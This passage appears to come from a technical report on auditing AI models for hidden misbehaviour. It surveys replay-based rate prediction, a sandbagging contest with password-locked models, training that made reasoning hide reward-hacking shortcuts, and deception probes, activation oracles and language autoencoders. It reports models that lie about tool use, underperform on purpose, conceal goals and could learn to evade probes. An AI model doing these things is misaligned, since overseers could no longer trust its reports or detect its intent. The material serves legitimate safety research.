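
1. It takes a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, from users who allow such use, and removes identifying details.
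2. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, which removes the older model's reply.
3. The new model writes a reply instead.
4. Another model checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. An automated audit also looks for new kinds.
5. The share of bad replies becomes the predicted rate. After release, OpenAI measures the actual rate in the same way.

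The company analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It measured the error of each prediction as a factor:

error = the larger of predicted rate / actual rate and actual rate / predicted rate

The median error was a factor of 1.5. If the actual rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would have been 15 or 6.7 in 100,000, which is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a rare one.

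Some predictions were much worse. For GPT-5.4, the replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5. In a retrospective analysis, they also found that a replay would have revealed calculator hacking before it first reached users, in GPT-5.1.

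The replay was also no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one. In GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than this simple forecast for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It did better where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the cases a developer most needs to know about before release, and was more accurate in eight of 11. Across releases, it correctly predicted the direction of 92% of changes this large for the kinds of harmful content that OpenAI's older method also covered. The older method, which uses difficult prompts that had made earlier models fail, was right for 54%.

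The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 predictions before looking at the actual rates, but the predictions included a change to the method made after the model's release, so they were not strictly made in advance.

The most important result for the same-record argument is that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. If a model can't tell a replay from real use, it can't hide a tendency only in the replay. However, the researchers had GPT-5.2 continue its own earlier conversations for this check. A new model would have to continue conversations that an older model began, and the check doesn't show whether it would notice the difference in style.

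OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case, yet a service with a million conversations a day would have one roughly every ten days. A model that misbehaves only when it has an unusual opportunity, such as access to the system that monitors it, might never get that opportunity in a sample of ordinary chats.

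AI agents are harder to test this way because they act on files and websites that constantly change, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore used another model to simulate the responses of the agent's tools. At first, a model given one real and one simulated transcript, and asked to pick the real one, chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulating model had the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

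Outside auditors, such as regulators and researchers, rarely have access to a company's conversations. Williams and colleagues tried the same method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and replaying the conversations correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. Public data is therefore a useful option for outside auditors, although nobody knows yet whether it works as well for other developers' models.

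The screening company could replay last year's applications through a new version of its model. The sample would contain the right share of applicants who mention Calder, but a grader that reads one decision at a time would probably miss the model's preference, since each rejection looks reasonable. The preference is visible only when somebody compares the decisions for similar applicants.

### A contest over hidden abilities

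A model can sandbag, or hide an ability, by making mistakes that look genuine. The UK government's AI Security Institute studied this with partners from the research organisation FAR.AI and from Anthropic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to work out which were underperforming on purpose.

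Two of the five models were sandbagging. The red team had trained a capable model, Llama 3.3 70B, to imitate the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B unless the input contained a secret password. One version, Cedar, did this on many kinds of test, while the other, Oak, did it only on hacking challenges. By using the password, the red team could prove that the models still had the ability.

The other three models were harmless, but two had odd behaviours meant to arouse suspicion. Baobab overused double negatives, as did Oak, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. The third, Yew, was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing.

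The blue team first had 160 person-hours to examine the models without training them, and it classified only Oak correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for release. It found Yew's behaviour suspicious although Yew was Llama 3.1 8B, the same model the team was using as its trusted baseline. The team had expected Yew to be more capable and took its ordinary mistakes for deliberate ones.

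The blue team then had another 80 person-hours and was now allowed to fine-tune the models. It caught Cedar and cleared Maple, but became less suspicious of Oak, so it ended with two correct answers out of five.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar, and raised false alarms about harmless models |
| Prompts meant to improve performance | Often helped harmless models as much as Cedar |
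| Probes for deception | Pointed to Cedar, but gave false alarms on double negatives |
| Fine-tuning on one correct answer from the same test | Restored full performance in Cedar and Oak, and improved some harmless models |
| Fine-tuning on a different test | Exposed Cedar but not Oak |
| Fine-tuning the model not to refuse requests | Brought no improvement in either sandbagger |

Cedar demonstrates the same-record argument in practice. The red team trained Cedar to match the weaker model's word probabilities as well as its answers, and Cedar's mistakes looked like the weaker model's. In an earlier trial with simpler models, whose training was based on instructions to underperform, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers by reading transcripts and raised no false alarms.

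Prompting failed because the blue team never found a principled way to tell a suspicious improvement from a normal one. The team tried sixteen system prompts, some of them Bible verses or other text that should not have helped an honest model, but harmless models often improved anyway.

Fine-tuning worked better because it changed the model instead of only observing it. A model that already has an ability may start using it after just one example, while a weaker model usually has to learn the ability first. But the difference was not always clear. Baobab improved by ten percentage points on difficult science questions, which kept the blue team suspicious. According to an analysis after the contest, fine-tuning would have raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 points, although the password raised it by only 13. The size of the improvement therefore doesn't show how much a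 model was hiding.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers briefly train models on the kind of task they are about to test, to remove any sandbagging, even if they can't tell whether the model was sandbagging. The EU's Code of Practice also suggests fine-tuning for this purpose. The method works poorly when testing for harmful tendencies. If an auditor trains a model on an example of blackmail and the model then blackmails someone, the training may have created the tendency.

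The method also requires a correct answer to train on, which may not exist for the hardest tasks. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) tested training with a supervisor less capable than the model. Training the model to imitate the supervisor's answers, and then on rewards from the supervisor, recovered 86% to 99% of normal performance, though neither step was enough alone. But recognition is a problem for training as well as for testing. When the researchers built a model that could distinguish training from ordinary use, recovery on Olympiad mathematics with the weakest supervisor fell from 88% to 36%.

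The UK contest was small. It had ten models, including those in the trial, and one blue team, and both final sandbaggers used the same base model. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms for its own reasons. On the other hand, the red team directly trained its models to underperform, without reasoning about why. A model that decided for itself to underperform might reveal the plan in its written reasoning.

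### What written reasoning adds

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. An auditor who can read it may find a reason for an otherwise ambiguous action. For instance, if a coding assistant leaves a bug in a program, the code alone may not show whether the assistant missed the bug or noticed it and decided not to mention it. When the record includes written reasoning, two models with the same answers can leave different records, so the same-record argument no longer applies.

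A model's written reasoning is an output, produced in the same way as its answer. A language model can compute hundreds of thousands of activations for each token, but the text records only the resulting token. The model takes its earlier text as input, so the reasoning can affect the answer, and on a long problem the model may depend on it to keep track of intermediate results. The model can also use information that it never writes down, as the models in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests did with race.

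It is uncertain how much auditors gain from reading a model's reasoning. When Williams and colleagues measured several kinds of misalignment in the WildChat replay, the average error was 2.5 when the grader could read the reasoning and 3.1 when it couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. They expect the reasoning to matter more for some kinds of misbehaviour than for others, and graders often depend on it to recognise deception.

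Training can also easily make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high score without doing the task properly) also affected the model's reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

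If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen mentions fall from about 89 to about 80, and could have concluded that the model was becoming more honest. The reasoning was still useful, since nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts still appeared in it, but it was no longer a reliable measure of how often they occurred.

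Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Other developers have made the same mistake. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses several incidents at Anthropic (CoT, or "chain of thought", is another name for written reasoning). It warns that the reasoning may make deliberate misbehaviour look accidental, and that later models could inherit the problem if their training starts from earlier models' reasoning. It adds that Anthropic's risk report relies little on written reasoning, which limits the damage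 to the company's safety claims.

Models can also become less revealing without a penalty, for example if their training data describes how people monitor them. Some can deliberately control what they write, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5.1. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than any current model, but that nobody knew when Google released it because the benchmark for it did not exist yet.

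An auditor who wants to use written reasoning as evidence therefore needs the training history as well as the transcripts. The auditor has to find out whether any reward or penalty depended on the reasoning, and whether the model learned from the output of an earlier model trained that way. Public system cards may not contain this information. A developer's honest assurance that it never trained on the reasoning could also be wrong, because the incidents at Google and Anthropic were accidents. Checking that assurance would require the training code and the records of what each reward was based on.

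## Probes and interventions for a property named in advance

Training can change what a model writes in its reasoning without changing what it does, so an auditor with internal access can examine the model's activations instead. The simplest tool is a probe, which tests them for one property, such as whether a reply is a lie. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on how neural networks work internally, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out that probes can find only properties that someone has already chosen to look for. A probe for lies would therefore not reveal the screening model's preference for Calder.

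### How a linear probe works

Building a linear probe for lies takes five steps:

1. Collect replies from the model and label each one as honest or a lie.
2. Run the model on each reply and record its activations at a chosen layer. For one token, these form a list of numbers, h.
3. Find a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, that give lies high scores and honest replies low ones, where score = w·h + b.
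4. Choose a threshold above which a reply counts as a lie.
5. Test the probe on replies that played no part in the earlier steps.

The expression w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. With two activations, h = (3, 1), weights w = (1, 2) and b = −4, the score is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1. In a large language model, h and w each contain thousands of numbers. One can also picture the weights as a direction in the space of possible activations, with the score measuring how far h lies along it.

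The usual way to find the weights is logistic regression. It converts the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), which is 73% in the example, and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. A simpler method subtracts the average activations for honest replies from the average for lies and uses the difference as the weights. Since a reply has many tokens, auditors usually average the activations over all of them.

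Labelling is often the hardest part, because a false statement is only a lie if the model believes something else. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) mostly avoids this problem by using replies that contradict something earlier in the same conversation, such as the result of a tool the model has just used. Its probes are meant to detect statements the model believes to be false, which excludes true statements meant to mislead.

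### Thresholds and false alarms

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published probes for detecting strategic deception. They instructed a model to be honest or deceptive, recorded its activations on simple factual statements, and trained the probes to tell the two conditions apart. Seth and Sankarapu cite AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for these probes in realistic scenarios. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probes detected 95% to 99% of deceptive replies.

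The 1% rate applies to replies from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The rate could be very different for fiction, role-play or an agent's work on a company's files. In the UK sandbagging contest, for example, probes for deception raised false alarms about models that used double negatives.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, also found a discrepancy in how the original code set the threshold. The code pooled the scores of individual tokens from all the Alpaca replies, which gave long replies more weight, when it should have averaged the scores within each reply. After Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the share of deceptive replies caught in a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

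Even a probe that performs as well as the published figures will mostly raise false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000,000 replies, of which 100 are deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%:

| | Deceptive replies | Honest replies |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are right, so a single alarm is not enough to conclude that a reply is deceptive. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. The probe is still useful for screening, because a flagged reply is 94 times as likely to be deceptive as a randomly chosen one, and running a slower check on 10,094 replies takes far less work than running it on a million.

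A high AUROC does not solve this problem, because it summarises performance across all possible thresholds, including ones that nobody could use in practice. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, gave AI agents everyday tasks such as returning a purchase, put them under pressure, and had an AI judge identify misleading reports. They tested a probe for false claims on 332 runs by Google's Gemini, 37 of which contained such a claim. Its AUROC was 0.979, but the share of deceptive runs it caught depended heavily on the threshold:

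| False alarms per neutral turn | Deceptive runs caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 |
| 2% | 21 of 37 |
| 5% | 37 of 37 |

These false-alarm rates are per turn, and the runs in the study averaged 16 turns. If errors on different turns were independent, a 5% rate would produce at least one false alarm in 56% of honest 16-turn runs. Errors probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower the figure, but an auditor who wanted to catch every deceptive run would still have to investigate many honest ones.

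Zhang and colleagues fed the transcripts to an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probe on that model's activations rather than Gemini's. Outside auditors can use this method without any access to the model they are investigating, but it can't show what Gemini represented when it wrote the report.

### How much access helps in detecting lies

Goyal and colleagues measured the value of access more directly in the lie-detection part of their study of access, data and computing power. They used four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, made by Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Each model judged whether simple statements were true, sometimes with a hidden instruction to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had this instruction and gave a wrong answer to a question it could otherwise answer correctly. The simulated auditor saw the question and reply but not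 the instruction.

| Labelled transcripts | Hidden layers the auditor could read | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | None | 0.90 |
| 100 | One | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | One | 0.98 |

Adding one layer of activations therefore helped slightly more than using 30 times as many transcripts. Nearly all of the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, which raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, while each additional layer added 0.01 or less. For this task, a developer could give an auditor most of the benefit of internal access by sharing the activations of a single layer.

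The benefit of full access varied between models. With only the text of the replies, the AUROC was 0.91 for Google's Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral's model. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral's model. Mistral's model was also the only one for which more transcripts could make up for the missing layers. If a law based its access requirement on tests of Gemma, auditors of another model might get too little access.

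### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

With the most data and full access, Goyal and colleagues' auditor averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie it was trained on and 0.67 on three other kinds. It did best on lies in which a model misdescribes itself, where the model may also be following an instruction to lie. It did no better than guessing when Llama or Mistral's model chose a wrong answer because the user seemed to have harmful intentions.

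When the auditor had access to hidden layers, training it on more transcripts lowered its AUROC on unfamiliar lies by about 0.02 on average. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the auditor was learning details specific to the training set, such as traces of the instruction to deceive.

Their transcripts come from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025. According to Cooney and colleagues, two established types of detector, including Apollo's, performed close to chance in many of the collection's settings.

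In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) examined whether the activations lacked the information or the probes failed to detect it. They trained one set of probes on other kinds of lies and another on examples of the same kind as those in the test. The AUROCs below are for logistic regression probes about two-thirds of the way through the layers of Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model.

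| Kind of lie | Trained on other lies | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Misdescribing itself, for instance as human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Giving a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it has dangerous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The activations contained plenty of information about all four kinds of lie. The comparison is slightly uneven because the probes in the last column read activations after a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?" But a probe trained on other lies scored only 0.12 to 0.55 using the same question.

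An AUROC of 0.13 is worse than guessing and means an honest reply usually scored higher than a lie. The lies in the last row resemble the refusals that developers train models to give, which may be why they received low scores. An auditor could reverse the scores, but would need labelled examples of that kind of lie to know that reversing them was right. Some labels in the collection may also be wrong. When Cooney and colleagues checked Llama's wrong answers in harmful contexts, their AI reviewer disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels. But random labelling mistakes would pull the AUROC towards 0.5, so they can't explain why it was 0.13.

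Probes for truthfulness can also fail on flattery. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on one kind worked well on the others, but its AUROC was only about 0.55 (0.5 is chance) on cases where a model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all five kinds and on these flattery cases did well on every one.

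They also found that training a model to be a chat assistant makes this transfer harder. In the largest Llama model they tested, probes for ordinary falsehoods scored 0.74 on flattery before that training and 0.62 after it. An auditor who has validated a probe on a model should therefore test the probe again after any further training.

One remedy is to make the probe ignore features peculiar to its training examples. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, split the activations of a small Llama model into components and asked a language model which ones seemed to represent deception in general. Using only those components closed 78% of the gap to the best achievable result on an insider-trading test, but 25% on a sandbagging test.

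### Models trained to lie

Most of these tests use models that have been told to lie or put under pressure. An auditor looking for a hidden objective is more concerned with lies that come from training. Cooney and colleagues built 13 planted-defect models, each trained to have a known fault. Some invented academic citations, for example, and others did badly at mathematics on purpose. All denied it when asked, and the researchers kept only cases where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the behaviour.

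Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. On this measure, Apollo's method fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models. A new probe, which reads the activations at the model's yes-or-no answer to "did you lie in the last message?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Much of the drop for Apollo's method came from the threshold. Its AUROC was still 0.75, so lies tended to score higher than honest replies, but the threshold set on Alpaca no longer separated them.

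An AI judge that read the models' reasoning did much better, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the lie. They conclude that lie detectors can't yet support confident claims about what a model believes, though the detectors may still be useful alongside other tools.

Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results with more data and larger probes. They collected 163,016 transcripts covering 28 types of material and trained probes that combine information from several layers and many tokens. They also added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" after each reply and compared the probe's score for the answer "Yes" with its score for "No". This cancels out anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally. However, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that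 the follow-up question greatly improved detection on one dataset for Llama models but made it somewhat worse for Qwen models.

The probes were tested on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' project. The probes had to distinguish a model's false denials of its own goal from its true denials of goals it did not have. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five models, and 0.81 and 0.83 for two that concealed the user's gender. It was 0.63 for the eighth, which underperformed at mathematics, but rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. Poor transfer is therefore at least partly a fixable problem with the training data.

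However, the activations may not have been necessary. Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared how likely the model was to answer "yes" or "no" to the question about truthfulness, which requires only word probabilities. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for their most flexible probe.

The probe showed a more serious weakness on the eighth model, which Hollinsworth and colleagues trained to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to behave normally with users of the free service. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers, at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 2% of those to free users. The researchers suggest that the model, as an assistant for free users, might not "believe" it has the goal. An auditor who questioned it only as a free user would probably clear it, even with full access to its activations.

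Training a model until a probe stops flagging it can ruin the probe, because the model may learn to evade detection instead of becoming more honest.

### Testing whether the model uses the information

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend treating a probe's result as a hypothesis, which an auditor can test by changing the activations while the model runs.

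One way is ablation, which removes the information. If a probe has found a direction w, the auditor subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

In the earlier example, w·h and w·w are both 5, so h′ = (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1). w·h′ is 0, as it would be for any other h, so the probe now gives every input the same score. The model then completes its calculation with h′ in place of h.

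In the Calder example, the probability of an interview was 0.64 with the Calder line and 0.60 without it. If ablating the direction lowers the first figure to 0.60 and leaves the second unchanged, the model was probably using that direction to favour Calder. The auditor should also remove a few random directions for comparison, because removing any direction can push the activations into unusual combinations and disrupt the model.

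If ablation changes nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may not use the information or may have other copies of it. Ying and colleagues found at least five directions, all at right angles to one another, that each separated true from false statements well across all their kinds of truth, so removing one would have left at least four others. Auditors can keep removing directions and training new probes until none succeeds, but each removal also deletes more of what the model needs for other purposes.

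Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". If copying one component's activations from the Italy prompt into the France prompt changes the answer from Paris to Rome, that component carries information about the country. The test can't reveal what the two prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

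An auditor could patch activations from an application that mentions Calder into an otherwise identical one that does not. If patching one layer at the position of the employer's name raises the probability of an interview from 0.60 to 0.63, that patch reproduces three-quarters of the four-point preference. This helps locate the preference inside the model, but a full search of an 80-layer model with a 1,000-token application would take 80,000 runs, one for each combination of layer and token. The auditor can use gradients to estimate the effects faster and choose the most promising places to patch.

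With steering, the auditor adds a multiple of w to the activations and sees how the output changes. If adding the Calder direction to other people's applications gets them more interviews, the direction can influence the decision. But a large enough multiple may have effects that never occur in normal use, so the auditor should keep it within the range found in real applications.

Ying and colleagues tested their truth directions by steering the model along them. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Steering along the general direction, which distinguished true from false statements of every kind, made its answers slightly worse. The general direction is probably more useful for detecting lies, but the model may not use it to produce its answers.

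## Describing activations without knowing what to look for

An auditor would train a probe for the Calder preference only after suspecting it. Four other tools turn activations into something a person can read, so the auditor can look for anything odd. In the table, an "activation" is the full list of numbers at one layer for one token.

| Tool | What the auditor supplies | What the tool returns |
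|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | An activation | A few active features from a long learned list |
| Activation oracle | One or more activations and a question | An answer in words |
| Natural language autoencoder | An activation | A short description in words |
| Jacobian lens | An activation | A ranked list of single tokens |

### Sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons are hard to interpret, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation, h, in terms of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept:

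f = max(0, Wh + b)

ĥ = Vf + c

The first line gives every feature on the list a strength, f, which is zero for most of them. The second line rebuilds the activation from those strengths by adding up one fixed direction per feature. In the basic version, training looks for the values of W, V, b and c that minimise:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

Here ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The other term adds up the strengths, which pushes the network to use few features, and λ sets the weight of this term. If λ is 0.1, a rebuilt activation with a squared difference of 2 and a total strength of 10 has a loss of 3, while one with a squared difference of 1 and a total strength of 40 has a loss of 5. Training would favour the less accurate version because its total strength is much lower.

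Nobody chooses the features, and they come without labels, so an auditor finds out what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. In the screening case, the auditor could list the features that are more active in accepted applications than in rejected ones. If one of them responded mainly to Calder, the auditor would have found the preference without having suspected it beforehand. But the list might contain no such feature, especially if the text used to train the SAE rarely mentioned Calder.

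SAEs have often done worse than simpler tools on practical tasks. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data, and the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on SAE features with ordinary probes. Averaged across datasets, plain logistic regression did better in every condition they tested. They warn in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that a low reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is.

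Most of these tests were about properties named in advance, which is where probes do best. Anthropic argues that an SAE can, at least in principle, break an activation down completely and reveal things nobody thought to look for. This is hard to test because nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare with the learned ones, as *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' results does bear on discovery, though. They found that simpler methods were about as good as SAEs at exposing spurious correlations in data, such as one between working at Calder and being a good candidate.

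### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the oracle a prompt with a row of placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At an early layer of the oracle, they add one activation from the model under study, v, to the oracle's own activation, h, at each placeholder:

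h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The scaling makes the added activation as large as the one already there. The oracle then writes its answer in the usual way.

The oracles' training data consisted of about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words just before or after the point an activation came from. For a model with 8 billion parameters, training took only 10 hours on a single high-end chip.

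The oracles were the best method on three of four auditing tasks. In one task, 20 models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internals. In another, models followed hidden instructions, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used internals, but simply prompting the model worked better than both. Karvonen and colleagues had trained the oracles only on activations from the original models, before anyone added the secrets, so the ability carried over to altered versions. But the oracle's answers on the secret-word task were wrong about four times out of five, which makes them of little use to an auditor, and it usually gives an answer even when it has little evidence.

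The source of an oracle's answer can also be unclear. Anthropic gives the example of a model whose activations represent several facts about a user, but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle might infer that conclusion itself and report it as if it were already in the activations.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, found signs of this problem when they tried the published oracles for Alibaba's Qwen3 models on safety-related tasks. Of 77 answers, 38 were vague or generic. Many of the rest could have come from what they call text inversion, in which an oracle works out the surrounding text and answers from that. An oracle can do this because more than half of its training examples involve predicting nearby words. An auditor with the transcript could answer the same way without any activations.

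They therefore designed tasks in which the nearby text doesn't help. In one, a model worked on problems that were either complete or missing a key fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. The researchers picked out 54 neutral phrases that appeared in both versions, so the wording didn't reveal which version the model was working on. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing fact. In another task, the oracle had to predict the answer to a sum before the model wrote it. It kept producing 10 and 12, including for sums whose answers were −8,369 and 138.

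The oracles did better on tasks closer to their training. They detected when the researchers had slightly steered a model towards talking like a pirate, before the text visibly changed. On topics censored in China, however, an oracle sometimes revealed more when it received no activations, which means it was answering from its own knowledge. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version, recommends also asking every question without activations as a standard check.

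Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, think part of the criticism is too harsh. Qwen oracles tend to answer "no" to everything, which hides what they can detect. On a task about sycophancy, where a model bends its answer to suit the user, an oracle's answers were right half the time, no better than guessing. But the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.83. The tendency to answer "no" can't fully explain the poor results, because Jakkli and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.60 in their own sycophancy test.

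Asking repeatedly also helps. On a secret-word task, 46.6% of single answers were right. When Bauer and colleagues asked ten times and kept only cases where at least eight answers agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right. Only 19.4% of cases met that threshold, so an auditor would get no answer for the rest.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that training an oracle on activations from the suspect model itself can backfire, because the oracle may learn to miss the concept the model is hiding.

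An oracle saves the auditor from training a new probe for each property, but the auditor still has to decide what to ask. A broad question like "Why did this applicant get an interview?" may produce a vague answer about skills. The auditor could instead ask "Does the applicant's former employer matter?", but that requires having already guessed most of the problem, and the wording may prompt the oracle to say yes.

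### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented the method at Anthropic in May 2026. Like an SAE, it has to rebuild the activation, but from a written description instead of a set of features. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

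1. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces a list of numbers, ĥ, which should match the original activation.

Training adjusts both parts to reduce the reconstruction loss, which is the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² over many activations. The verbaliser earns a higher reward when the reconstructor can do more with its description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the share of variance explained:

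variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8, so their squared error was still 20% to 40% of what it would be with no description at all.

This loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score went up. The researchers now first train both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary texts, which produces readable descriptions and a score of 0.3 to 0.4 before the main training. They also checked whether the two parts had developed a private code. Rewording the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems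 to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The best demonstration of the method came from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied in a foreign language to messages written entirely in English. In one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared and portrayed the user as a Russian speaker writing in a second language. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They found the same pattern when the model switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before it began and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

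The model seemed to focus heavily on inferring the user's "real" language from very weak clues. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they later found such examples in the training data. This strongly supports the NLA's descriptions, because the faulty data existed whether or not the descriptions were accurate. It also shows the value of a tool that doesn't require auditors to start with a question, since few would have thought to ask whether the model treated the user as Russian. An outside auditor would have needed access to the training data to finish the investigation.

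The main fault of NLAs is that their descriptions contain made-up details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. These false claims usually fit the general topic, which makes them easy to believe. They remained about as common throughout training, even as the reconstruction improved.

An auditor can check a claim about the text by reading the text, but can't check a claim about the model's internal state that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust broad themes more than specifics, and give more weight to a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens. Both practices worked for claims they could check. When they deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any individual claim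 was true.

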